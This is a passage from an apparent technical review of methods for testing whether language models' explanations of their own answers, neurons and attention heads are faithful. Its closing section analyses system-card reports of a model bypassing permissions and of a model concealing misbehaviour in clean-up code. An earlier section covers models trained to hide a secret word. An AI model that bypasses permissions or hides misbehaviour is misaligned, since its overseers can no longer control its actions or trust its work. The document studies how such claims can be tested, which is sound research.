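In one test, 20 descriptions each left open a choice between two rules, A and B, such as keeping the original order or sorting. Six sets of inputs for each description gave 120 cases. In each case, a model saw the same description and the same three inputs twice, once with outputs that followed rule A and once with outputs that followed rule B, and wrote a program each time. It succeeded if both programs followed their assigned rules on new inputs. The five models succeeded in 11.1 to 65.8 per cent of cases.

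The best model, Qwen3.8-27B, could write all the programs, so its failures came from choosing the wrong rule:

| Information in the prompt | Programs that followed rule A | Programs that followed rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 81.4% | 14.7% |
| Description and examples of the rule | 95.6% | 70.3% |
| Description and the rule in words | 100% | 100% |

The models ran without step-by-step reasoning, and the largest had 27 billion parameters, so stronger models may learn more from examples. Even so, an explanation should include both the rule in words and an example.

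In the first row of the table, the model, given only the description, wrote a program for rule A about four times in five, which also suggests how CASCADE's tests and regenerated code can share an assumption. A tester can look for the ambiguity directly by asking for two different programs that fit the description and searching for an input on which their outputs differ.

### Premises that the explanation leaves out

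Some explanations are clear but imply nothing about a new question until someone adds a fact. Chen and colleagues included an example in their prompt for generating counterfactuals. A model answers that a bee hummingbird could not balance a scale with a pea on it, because the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1. The new question is whether a pea could balance a dollar bill. The expected answer is yes, because a dollar bill also weighs about 1 gram.

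The explanation gives the weight of the pea but not of the bill, so the predictor has to supply the bill's weight. If the target model uses 2 grams as the weight of a dollar bill, it will answer no, and the prediction will be wrong even though the model compared the weights as its explanation describes.

Chen and colleagues told predictors to follow the explanation wherever it applied and to use ordinary human knowledge for anything missing. They argued that finding out what the model knows for every counterfactual would take too long. Their rule makes sense for measuring whether an explanation misleads people, because people will fill the gaps with their own knowledge. It is less suitable for judging whether the explanation is faithful, because a model's mistaken belief about dollar bills, for example, would count against its explanation.

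A tester can separate the two by asking for the missing fact. The tester asks the model many times what a dollar bill weighs, in a new conversation so that the question doesn't affect the original answer. If the model nearly always answers 1 gram but still denies that a pea could balance the bill, that is evidence against the explanation. It isn't conclusive, because a model might give one figure when asked directly and rely on another when answering the question about the scale.

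People can also disagree about whether an explanation implies anything. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model's explanation for why a monkey would not outlive a human was that monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought this implied the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since the model would compare lifespans again. Others disagreed because the explanation gave no lifespan for either animal. Even with the rule that an explanation must imply an answer, agreement was moderate at best. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it was 0.50 for yes-or-no questions and 0.27 for choosing the better of two replies.

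### Exceptions added after a failure

The premise that a claim leaves out is often an exception to it. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who sometimes has chest pain when exercising. A model might suggest warming up properly and exercising less intensely. If the user adds that they recently started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might instead suggest stopping the supplement.

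If an explanation attributes the first reply to chest pain during exercise, a predictor would expect the same advice again. A defender could say that the explanation assumed no other likely cause. That assumption is sensible, but like any assumption added after a failed prediction, it needs its own test.

Suppose a predictor uses an explanation to forecast 100 answers and gets 80 right. If someone defending the explanation then excludes the 20 failures as special cases, the score rises to 100 per cent, as it would for any explanation. Now suppose the explanation included its exceptions from the start, and they exclude 25 of the questions, including 15 of the failures. The score is then 70 out of 75, or 93 per cent. This is a real result because exceptions set in advance can also exclude correct predictions, as these did in ten cases.

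The target model should declare the explanation's scope by listing the changes that would alter its answer before anyone writes the counterfactuals. Someone who hasn't seen its new answers then decides which questions fall within that scope. The tester reports both the accuracy and the share of questions covered, 93 and 75 per cent in this example, because an explanation could otherwise score well by covering very few questions. If someone thinks of a good exception later, the tester can add it and try the revised explanation on new questions. The scope also has to be definite, because an exception such as "unless other relevant factors apply" could excuse any failure.

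### Long answers

A predictor can forecast a yes or no exactly, but not the wording of a summary. If a model explains that a summary should include the key event, many summaries would fit. Limpijankit and colleagues therefore checked whether particular pieces of information appeared in the answer.

In one study, GPT-4 Turbo summarised news articles, replied to medical questions from a Taiwanese health website, and explained each answer. It then split each explanation into units, such as "the key event" or "persistent nasal discharge", and wrote three new inputs to which the explanation should apply. Human annotators kept an input only if it contained every relevant unit. They then checked the model's new answer for the units that the explanation implied. Precision here is the share of those units that appeared.

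| Measure | News summaries | Medical suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations that GPT-4 Turbo split correctly | 96% | 57% |
| New inputs to which the explanation applied | 74 of 76 | 52 of 90 |
| Precision, explanation written before the answer | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Precision, explanation written after the answer | 0.89 | 0.59 |

A larger automated comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3 had similar results, with precision from 0.66 to 0.93 for summaries and from 0.46 to 0.66 for medical suggestions. These models are all old, so the difference between the tasks matters more than the scores.

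The high scores for summaries may have little to do with the explanations. The researchers prompted the model to describe only general themes, and almost any competent summary of a news article includes the key event. They did not measure how often the same units appeared in summaries by models that had given different explanations. The metric also checks only for omissions, so copying the entire article would earn a perfect score.

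The medical scores are hard to interpret for a different reason. GPT-4 Turbo made mistakes in splitting 13 of the 30 medical explanations. In one, it recorded "possible heat-induced asthma" as a symptom when the explanation had given it as a possible cause. As a check, the researchers put the original explanation in the prompt and had the model answer the new questions again, which raised precision to 1.00. They concluded that the scores were low because the model didn't follow its explanations, not because of their method. The check shows that an answer that follows the explanation can pass, but not that the explanation implied the same advice for the new patient, who might have mentioned a caffeine supplement.

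Chen and colleagues suggested another way to test long answers. A predictor reads the explanation and picks the model's real output from a set that includes fakes. If the explanation is that names of people and places are important, the fakes should leave such names out. With three fakes, guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time, which would supply the missing baseline. The fakes need to be as good as the real output in other respects, or the predictor could pick the real one because it is better written.

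### An argument that existing tests do not suit self-explanations

The problems so far arise before the model runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with no experiments, argues that the usual tests would be unsuitable even for a clear claim. It describes self-explanations as highly plausible but questionably faithful, because a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how it reached that answer.

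Their criticism concerns tests that change the input and compare the outputs. They argue that these tests depend on three assumptions, which Jacovi and Goldberg set out in 2020, and that language models violate all of them:

- **The same predictions mean the same reasoning, and different predictions mean different reasoning.** But one model can give different answers and different explanations for an identical input. A single run therefore can't be definitive evidence about faithfulness.
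- **On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.** But removing a comma can change a model's answer, so inputs that look nearly identical to a person may not be similar for the model.
- **Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently.** But a model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. Some models still predict the sentiment of a text after researchers have removed every word that expresses it. Edited text can also be so unnatural that the model refuses to answer.

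Herrewijnen and colleagues still want researchers to study faithfulness, and they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. They propose that researchers also measure whether explanations help people make better decisions, and that people treat explanations as arguments to evaluate rather than as records of what the model did.

Testers can still check predictions about a nondeterministic model by running each prompt many times and comparing rates, allowing for sampling error, as Karvonen and colleagues did with Gemma. Rates can be stable even when individual outputs vary. In one part of their study, Liang and colleagues had Qwen3.6-27B attempt 175 programming problems twice from identical prompts. Only 44 of its answers were the same in both runs, but it solved 69 problems in one run and 73 in the other. Mayne and colleagues varied the prompts and the group of predictors,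 and found that explanations still helped the predictors.

This reply answers the objection to single runs, but a rate describes a tendency, not the cause of any one answer. Suppose the screening model rejects an applicant in all 30 responses, citing experience in 18 explanations and education in 12. If adding experience reduces the rejections to 10, experience matters in general. But the result doesn't show whether the 12 explanations that cited education were false, because nobody can rerun those responses with only the experience changed. A person who received one of those explanations therefore still can't tell whether it was true of their own rejection.

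Repetition also doesn't solve the problem of sensitivity to wording. Running an edited prompt a thousand times will measure the edit's effect precisely, but won't show whether the edit's meaning or some accidental detail of its phrasing caused the effect. For that, the tester needs control edits that shouldn't matter. If ten harmless rewordings change the rejection rate by up to 20 percentage points, a 15-point change after adding experience is no evidence for the explanation.

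The objection about models that ignore their input partly supports testing. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that if an explanation attributes the model's answer to certain words, and the answer stays the same without them, this can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful.

### When every term has an exact definition

Most of these problems disappear in a small artificial world. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) tested claims that language models make when they explain the decisions of a separate policy, which is a rule that chooses an action in every situation. One of their seven environments is a slippery four-by-four grid, where an agent tries to reach a goal without falling into a hole and may slide sideways when it moves. Others include ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, a stock-trading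 task and a dam.

Because each environment has a complete mathematical description, a program called a model checker can compute the exact probability of reaching the goal from any state. The terms in an explanation then each have one meaning. A state is a dead end if the probability of reaching the goal from it is zero. It is a bottleneck if every successful run must pass through it. The best action is the one that gives the highest probability of success if the agent chooses perfectly afterwards. A program can therefore check the dead-end claim in "The agent avoided that square because it was a dead end" without a translator.

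Gross and Spieker asked language models about such facts, favouring questions that were likely to be difficult, and required answers in a fixed format that software could read. The reasoning model Qwen3.5 averaged 85 per cent and the mid-size Gemma 4 31B averaged 70. The very small Gemma 3 1B scored 43, below the 51 for random guessing. Qwen3.5 scored 99 per cent on the river puzzle but only 59 on scheduling jobs, where guessing scored 53.

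The gap between the two better models is less certain than it looks. In four environments, every model and the random guesser scored exactly 0 or 1 on two types of question, which suggests that each type had only one question there. Qwen3.5 got all eight of these questions right, while Gemma 4 31B missed three. Each type of question has equal weight in an environment's average, so those three answers account for more than a third of the gap.

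Gross and Spieker call passing these tests a necessary condition for faithful explanations. If a model wrongly classifies a square as a dead end, an explanation that relies on this claim is wrong about the environment, however convincing it sounds. The condition applies only to explanations that contain such claims. A model that cannot identify dead ends could still give a faithful explanation such as "The policy always moves right."

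Passing the tests doesn't show that an explanation is true, because they check facts about the environment and not the reason for the policy's choice. Suppose a policy always moves right, and on one square that is the best action. A model that passes every test might produce the explanation that the policy moved right because this gave the best chance of reaching the goal. The model checker would confirm that moving right was best, but the explanation would still be false. To find the error, a tester would have to put the agent on a square where moving right leads into a hole and see that the policy still moves right.

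## Claims about what happens inside the model

Moving the agent to another square can expose a policy that always moves right, but sometimes no ordinary input can tell two mechanisms apart. These two Python functions both add up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*:

```
def total_loop(n):
    s = 0
    for k in range(1, n + 1):
        s = s + k
    return s

def total_formula(n):
    return n * (n + 1) // 2
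```

Both return 15 for 5 and 5050 for 100, and they agree on every other whole number from 0 upwards. If someone gave the second function the docstring "Adds the numbers one at a time", every doctest of its results would pass and the docstring would still be false. A tester who wants to expose it has to look at something besides the result:

| Test | Loop | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Result for 5 | 15 | 15 |
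| Trace: values computed on the way | 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 | 30, 15 |
| Timing: 10 million instead of 1,000 | About 10,000 times as long | Almost no change |
| Intervention: add 2 to a value partway through | 17 | 16 |

To intervene, the tester pauses the program, changes a value and resumes it. Adding 2 to the loop's running total raises the result by 2, but adding 2 to the formula's product, 30, raises the result by only 1 because the formula then halves the product.

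Unintended inputs can also help distinguish the loop from the formula. For −3, the loop returns 0 and the formula returns 3. But the tester has to be lucky enough to have such an input, and must also know what each mechanism would do with it.

### "I carried the 1"

A language model's explanation of how it does arithmetic makes the same kind of claim as the docstring. Checking that claim requires looking at the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Most layers contain both neurons and attention heads. A neuron computes a single number from one token's list, while an attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, the head assigns weights that add up to 1 to the tokens it draws information from. In most current models, these are the token itself and the ones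 before it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024, for the sum of 36 and 59. It answered 95. When asked how it got that answer, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

To see what the model had computed, the researchers built a substitute for it that replaces the neurons with 30 million "features". Each feature is active on few inputs and is often easy to interpret. They then traced which features influenced which and found two parallel pathways. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model didn't need to carry a digit.

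Part of Haiku's explanation is right, since the second pathway amounts to a memorised table of one-digit sums. Its claim to carry the 1 is false, but not every intervention would show that. Lindsey and colleagues found the same "6 plus 9" feature active in a journal citation, where the model was predicting the year of volume 36 from a starting point of 1959. When they swapped the feature for a "9 plus 9" feature, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature supplies the last digit, but it doesn't test whether the model carries, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1.

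A more telling test would be to replace "6 plus 9" with "1 plus 2" inside the model while it adds 36 and 59. If the model carries, the tens digit should lose its extra 1 and the answer should be 83. If it combines an estimate with a last digit, the answer should be the number near 92 that ends in 3, which is 93. Ordinary sums can't distinguish the two accounts because both predict the same answer.

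Lindsey and colleagues treat the tracing as a source of hypotheses because the substitute copies the model imperfectly, and they report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Newer models may also be better at describing their own processes. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes work in which GPT-5 could describe its decision processes about as well as people can describe theirs, while GPT-4o could not. But describing which considerations drove a decision is a different ability from describing how one adds, so the survey doesn't settle whether a current model would correctly explain how it computes 36 + 59.

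### Values that are present but may not be used

Finding a carry in the activations would not show that the model uses it. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied this with Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published versions from successive stages of training. Dalton trained probes, simple classifiers that read a value off the activations, which identified fairly reliably whether each column of a sum received a carry.

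Dalton then tried to change the carry. In 34 + 25, no carry reaches the tens column. If the model uses a stored carry, switching it from 0 to 1 should change the answer from 59 to 69. One method learned which part of the activations to swap between matched problems. It produced the predicted answer in 1 of 64 cases for an early version of the model and 8 of 64 for the final one. Replacing whole activations over a stretch of eight tokens produced it in none of 64 cases.

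These failures show that a successful reading establishes little by itself. They don't prove that the model doesn't use the carry. Dalton points out that the swaps may have been in the wrong places, or that the model may spread the carry over its activations in a way these methods can't capture.

The result was different for carries that the model had written down. When Olmo works step by step, one line may compute a carry and the next may use it. Dalton blocked the model's attention to both lines while it continued. In the final version, this changed the relevant digit more often than blocking a random pair of lines did. Blocking only the line that used the carry made little difference, possibly because the model could still get the value from the line before. The evidence is imperfect because blocking both lines also changed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing.

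If a model says "I carried the 1" to explain a sum, that may be accurate when it wrote out the steps but false when it answered immediately. A tester needs to know whether the model wrote out the steps.

Input-output tests can refute some claims about what happens inside a model, but they can't confirm them. Carrying works for numbers of any length, so a model that has learned the general method should be able to add longer numbers than it was trained on. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a small Llama model, trained on arithmetic, whose accuracy collapsed on longer numbers. This is evidence that the model hadn't learned the general method, but it isn't conclusive, because the model may have had trouble representing the longer numbers.

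### Testing a description of a neuron

A claim about one component is easier to test than a claim about a whole calculation. If a neuron responds to years, it should be active on text that mentions years and inactive on other text. A tester can write down these predictions, run the model on new text and check whether they hold.

In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* automatically generated and tested explanations for all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. As *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the procedure, GPT-4 read the five excerpts on which a neuron was most active, with the activations converted to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and wrote a short description of the neuron. Given only that description, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation on every token of other excerpts. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real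 activations, where 1 is perfect. The vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, ran stricter tests on 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They had a language model list words that fitted each description, put the words into sentences and checked whether the neuron was active on those words. They also searched a large body of text for whatever else activated the neuron. Only 64 per cent of the words that fitted a description activated its neuron, and the descriptions covered only 50 per cent of what activated the neurons. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

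The original scores were high because of how OpenAI chose the test excerpts, which were five with very high activations and five at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" and has the description "years 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about half of the words it covers, but the test can reveal this only if "2001" turns up in one of the random excerpts. If a fraction *f* of all excerpts contain it, the chance is

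1 − (1 − *f*)⁵ ≈ 5*f*

With one excerpt in a thousand, that is about 0.5 per cent. The description would almost certainly get a perfect score, just as Gemma's claim about `randomNum` passes with the inputs 10 and 0.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether changing neurons' activations changed the model's answers. GPT-2 can complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron encodes the year, replacing its activation with the one it had for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran tests like this on groups of neurons, for concepts such as numbers, places and verb tense. On most tasks, neurons chosen using GPT-4's descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen by how closely their activations followed the concept had far more effect, so the test could detect neurons that affected the answer. They never found a single neuron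 whose activation controlled an answer.

OpenAI acknowledged that its method described correlations and left out how a neuron affects the rest of the network. A neuron that is active on full stops might help the model predict a capital letter or count sentences, and the description "full stops" would score the same either way.

### Scores that do not depend on the description

More recent tests mostly check explanations of features instead of neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers usually get the features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In a common test, a language model reads a feature's description and some short texts with certain words marked, and judges whether the marked words fit the description.

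Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, asked how well a rule could do on such a test without the description. On the public website Neuronpedia, the software marked an average of 3.6 words in texts where the GPT-2 feature was inactive and 1.9 where it was active. A rule that only counted the marks, given the number the software used for inactive texts, scored 0.969. Language models that had read the descriptions scored 0.838, and guessing scores 0.5. A version of the rule that wasn't given the number for inactive texts still scored 0.902 on 500 other features, where the language models scored 0.844.

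Chen's result shows that a score of 0.838 on these texts is weak evidence about the quality of the description, even though the language models did not seem to be using the number of marks. Chen also built a test from text cut at random places, which removes such clues. On this test, one scorer's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it had the right description and at 0.013 when it had another feature's. The descriptions therefore contain information, though much less than the scores on the website might suggest. Chen found no evidence that published rankings of features were wrong.

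The control with swapped descriptions serves the same purpose as the empty explanation that Poché and colleagues recommend for forecasting experiments. Another reason to compare published scores carefully is that *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that most of the variation in such scores comes from choices in the testing procedure.

### Programs that stand in for attention heads

Vague wording also makes explanations hard to test. More than 30 per cent of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only toppings. Huang and colleagues suggested writing explanations in a programming language instead.

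*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) tests explanations of attention heads this way. Each explanation is a Python function that takes a sentence and returns a table of attention weights, with one row for each token. Running the function gives an exact prediction, so nobody has to interpret the explanation before testing it.

The researchers covered all 1,664 attention heads in four fairly small models: BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama 3.2 3B. For each head, they recorded the attention weights on simple children's stories and put a summary of the strongest ones into a prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote a function to reproduce the pattern, with access to ordinary tools for grammatical analysis. A function that didn't run scored zero. The researchers then showed Sonnet the sentences on which its function had done best and worst, and let it revise the function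 once. They kept whichever version did better on sentences that hadn't been used to write it. The full set of functions cost about $150.

To score a function, they compared its table *Â* with the head's real table *A*:

IoU = Σ min(*A*ᵢⱼ, *Â*ᵢⱼ) / Σ max(*A*ᵢⱼ, *Â*ᵢⱼ)

IoU stands for intersection over union, and identical tables score 1. Suppose a token gives weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three tokens, and the function puts all the weight on the first. Adding up the smaller of the two values for each of the three tokens gives 0.7, and adding up the larger gives 1.3. The score for this row is 0.7 divided by 1.3, or about 0.54, even though 70 per cent of the weight is in the right place.

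Hayes and colleagues then tried every function on every head and kept the best match for each head. The average score was 69 per cent for GPT-2, 74 for TinyLlama and 79 for Llama, and lower for BERT, in which tokens can also attend to later tokens. An appendix gives lower averages for GPT-2 and TinyLlama, 61 and 67 per cent. A score of 79 per cent means that roughly 88 per cent of the function's attention weight matches the head's.

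For 95.8 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9 per cent in TinyLlama, the best function was one that Sonnet had written for a different head. In TinyLlama, the functions written for the heads themselves averaged only 28 per cent. Sonnet was therefore not very good at explaining a particular head from its data. The method worked because it produced many candidates and tested them all. Many of the successful functions are very simple, and a large share of them direct most of the attention to the first token.

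### Replacing the heads

A function may closely match a head's attention weights and still miss how the head affects the model's output. Suppose a head gives 95 per cent of its attention to the first token and 5 per cent to the subject of the sentence, and the model uses the 5 per cent to choose between "is" and "are". A function that always picks the first token would score 0.90 but omit the attention to the subject, which is all the head contributes.

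Hayes and colleagues therefore put the functions into the running models. They replaced a chosen head's attention weights with the function's and ran the rest of the model as usual. This is a stronger test than matching because it measures errors in the explanation by their effect on the model's output, whereas the matching score counts all misplaced attention equally.

They replaced the best-matched heads first and measured perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about each next token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. With a quarter of the heads replaced, the smallest average increase they report is 16 per cent, which would raise a perplexity of 10 to 11.6. When they used functions from the wrong category, such as a grammatical function for a head that attends to the first token, perplexity rose by more than 1,000 per cent after they replaced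 only 5 to 10 per cent of the heads.

That comparison makes the functions look better than they are, because a wrong function gives the model misleading information. Deleting the heads is a fairer comparison. In GPT-2 and Llama, deleting heads did more damage than replacing them at every level tested. In TinyLlama, there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. The researchers think the first heads they replaced were mostly attention sinks, which attend mainly to the first token and contribute almost nothing.

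The same problem affects their results on six sets of multiple-choice questions. They could replace 30 to 40 per cent of the heads without a significant drop in accuracy, and they conclude that the functions almost completely capture what those heads do. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion, because deleting the heads gave nearly the same accuracy until about half of them were gone in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. If a model does as well without a head, almost any replacement for it would pass the test. Each set also had only 200 questions, which leaves a margin of error of up to 7 percentage points. The better evidence comes from tests in which the models kept working when a given share of heads was replaced, but not when the same share was deleted.

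Even a perfect replacement would leave part of the mechanism unexplained. For example, some of the functions use a grammar-analysis program to find the subject of a sentence, and GPT-2 contains no such program. Such a function reproduces where the head attends in a given text, but not how the model computes this, just as `total_formula` returns the same result as `total_loop` by a different method.

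### Tools that read activations

Researchers who want to know why a model did something can now have its activations translated into words. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools for this, using the claims from CHIVE, their pipeline for finding the causes of unexpected behaviour by editing prompts:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations that it receives as input.
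- A natural-language autoencoder writes a free description of the activations at a chosen token.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the most active features at a token, each with a short description.

The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It did this with no tool and with each of the tools, which it could call up to five times. The researchers repeated the test with two other predictors. The scores below give the chance that a predictor rated a random true claim above a random false one, for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B:

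| Information | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the transcript, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B and for different numbers of tool calls. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings, but it found none that helped.

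Each tool changed Opus's yes-or-no answer on roughly one claim in ten, mostly to a prediction that the edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false claims but fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true ones.

In one case, a user asked Gemma what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma requested data for a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing the default stopped the behaviour. Opus estimated from the transcript alone that this edit had a 56 per cent chance of mattering. The autoencoder's descriptions were about listing famous streamers, which was plausible because xqc is one. These descriptions led Opus to lower its estimate to 32 per cent.

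The outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. The researchers checked this for the natural-language autoencoder on 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour. The outputs that Opus had requested stated the cause outright for only 3 of these claims, or 0.6 per cent. Checking every token in the transcript raised the figure to 1.2 per cent. Vaguer hints appeared for 47 per cent of the true claims but also for 30 per cent of the false ones, and they added almost nothing to what Opus could infer from the transcript.

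### Why the same tools work on models with planted secrets

All three tools had done well in earlier experiments, in which researchers trained models to hide information and then tried to uncover it. One model was trained not to reveal a secret word. A successful strategy was to read the concepts active at the start of its reply and pick out any that appeared nowhere in the conversation, because the secret word stood out when nothing in the prompt accounted for it.

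Ordinary behaviour rarely leaves such a trace. Its cause is usually something in the prompt, such as the parameter names `max` and `min`, but the activations also reflect the rest of the prompt. The tester already has a list of possible causes and needs to know which one caused the behaviour.

Some people defend the tools as a source of hypotheses for other methods to test. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a puzzling behaviour. They described each behaviour, but not the suggested cause, to two older versions of Opus and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time. Four cases is a small sample, but a tool adds little if a capable model could have guessed the same cause without it.

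The researchers describe several limits to this negative result. They let the tools read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. Nobody knows the highest score that reading alone could achieve. The information might be in the activations in a form that these tools miss, or recovering it might require examining the model's weights. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in stories, and more deliberate behaviour may show up more clearly.

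### "The model viewed the bypass as legitimate"

Developers use these tools mainly for questions whose answers nobody can check by editing a prompt. In a post about their results, Karvonen and colleagues quote two statements from recent system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. One is that "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy", and the other is that a model knew its clean-up code was concealing misbehaviour.

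The first statement includes the claim that the model's activations represented the bypass as legitimate. A tool may support this directly, but its reading needs to be compared with readings taken when the same model does things the model describes as forbidden. If the tool detects legitimacy in those cases too, the original reading is weak evidence for the claim.

As Karvonen and colleagues point out, the statement is reassuring only because it suggests something further, that the model would not have bypassed the permissions if it had considered this illegitimate. A model could represent an action as legitimate and be ready to do it either way. To test the further claim, someone has to change the model's view of the bypass and nothing else, and every obvious way of doing so changes something else:

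| Change | Why a fall in bypasses might mislead |
|---|---|
| Add "Do not bypass permissions" to the prompt | The model may be obeying a new order, whatever its view was before |
| Add "Bypassing permissions breaks company policy" | The model may infer that someone is checking its work |
| Suppress the activations that represent legitimacy | The same activations may also carry other ideas, or the change may disrupt the task |

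A tester could try all three. If each reduced the bypasses by a similar amount, the explanation would become more credible, because the three methods have different side effects but the same intended change. If the bypasses continued, the tester would have to check that the change had worked, and a tool that reads activations could help. If the tool no longer detected a representation of legitimacy but the model still bypassed permissions as often as before, that would be evidence against the explanation, provided the tool was reliable.

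A reading taken after the bypass may reflect how the model represents what it has already done, which could differ from what led it to act. Asking the model doesn't avoid this problem. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that a model can produce the same report about itself whether or not it draws on a representation of its internal state, so the report alone can't show which process produced it.

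Where no clean change exists, nobody has tested what the model would do if it recognised the bypass as forbidden, which is what a developer most needs to know. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on these tools only as suggestive evidence. They also recommend separating what a tool revealed from what a reader could already see in the transcript. Most case studies in system cards omit this comparison.
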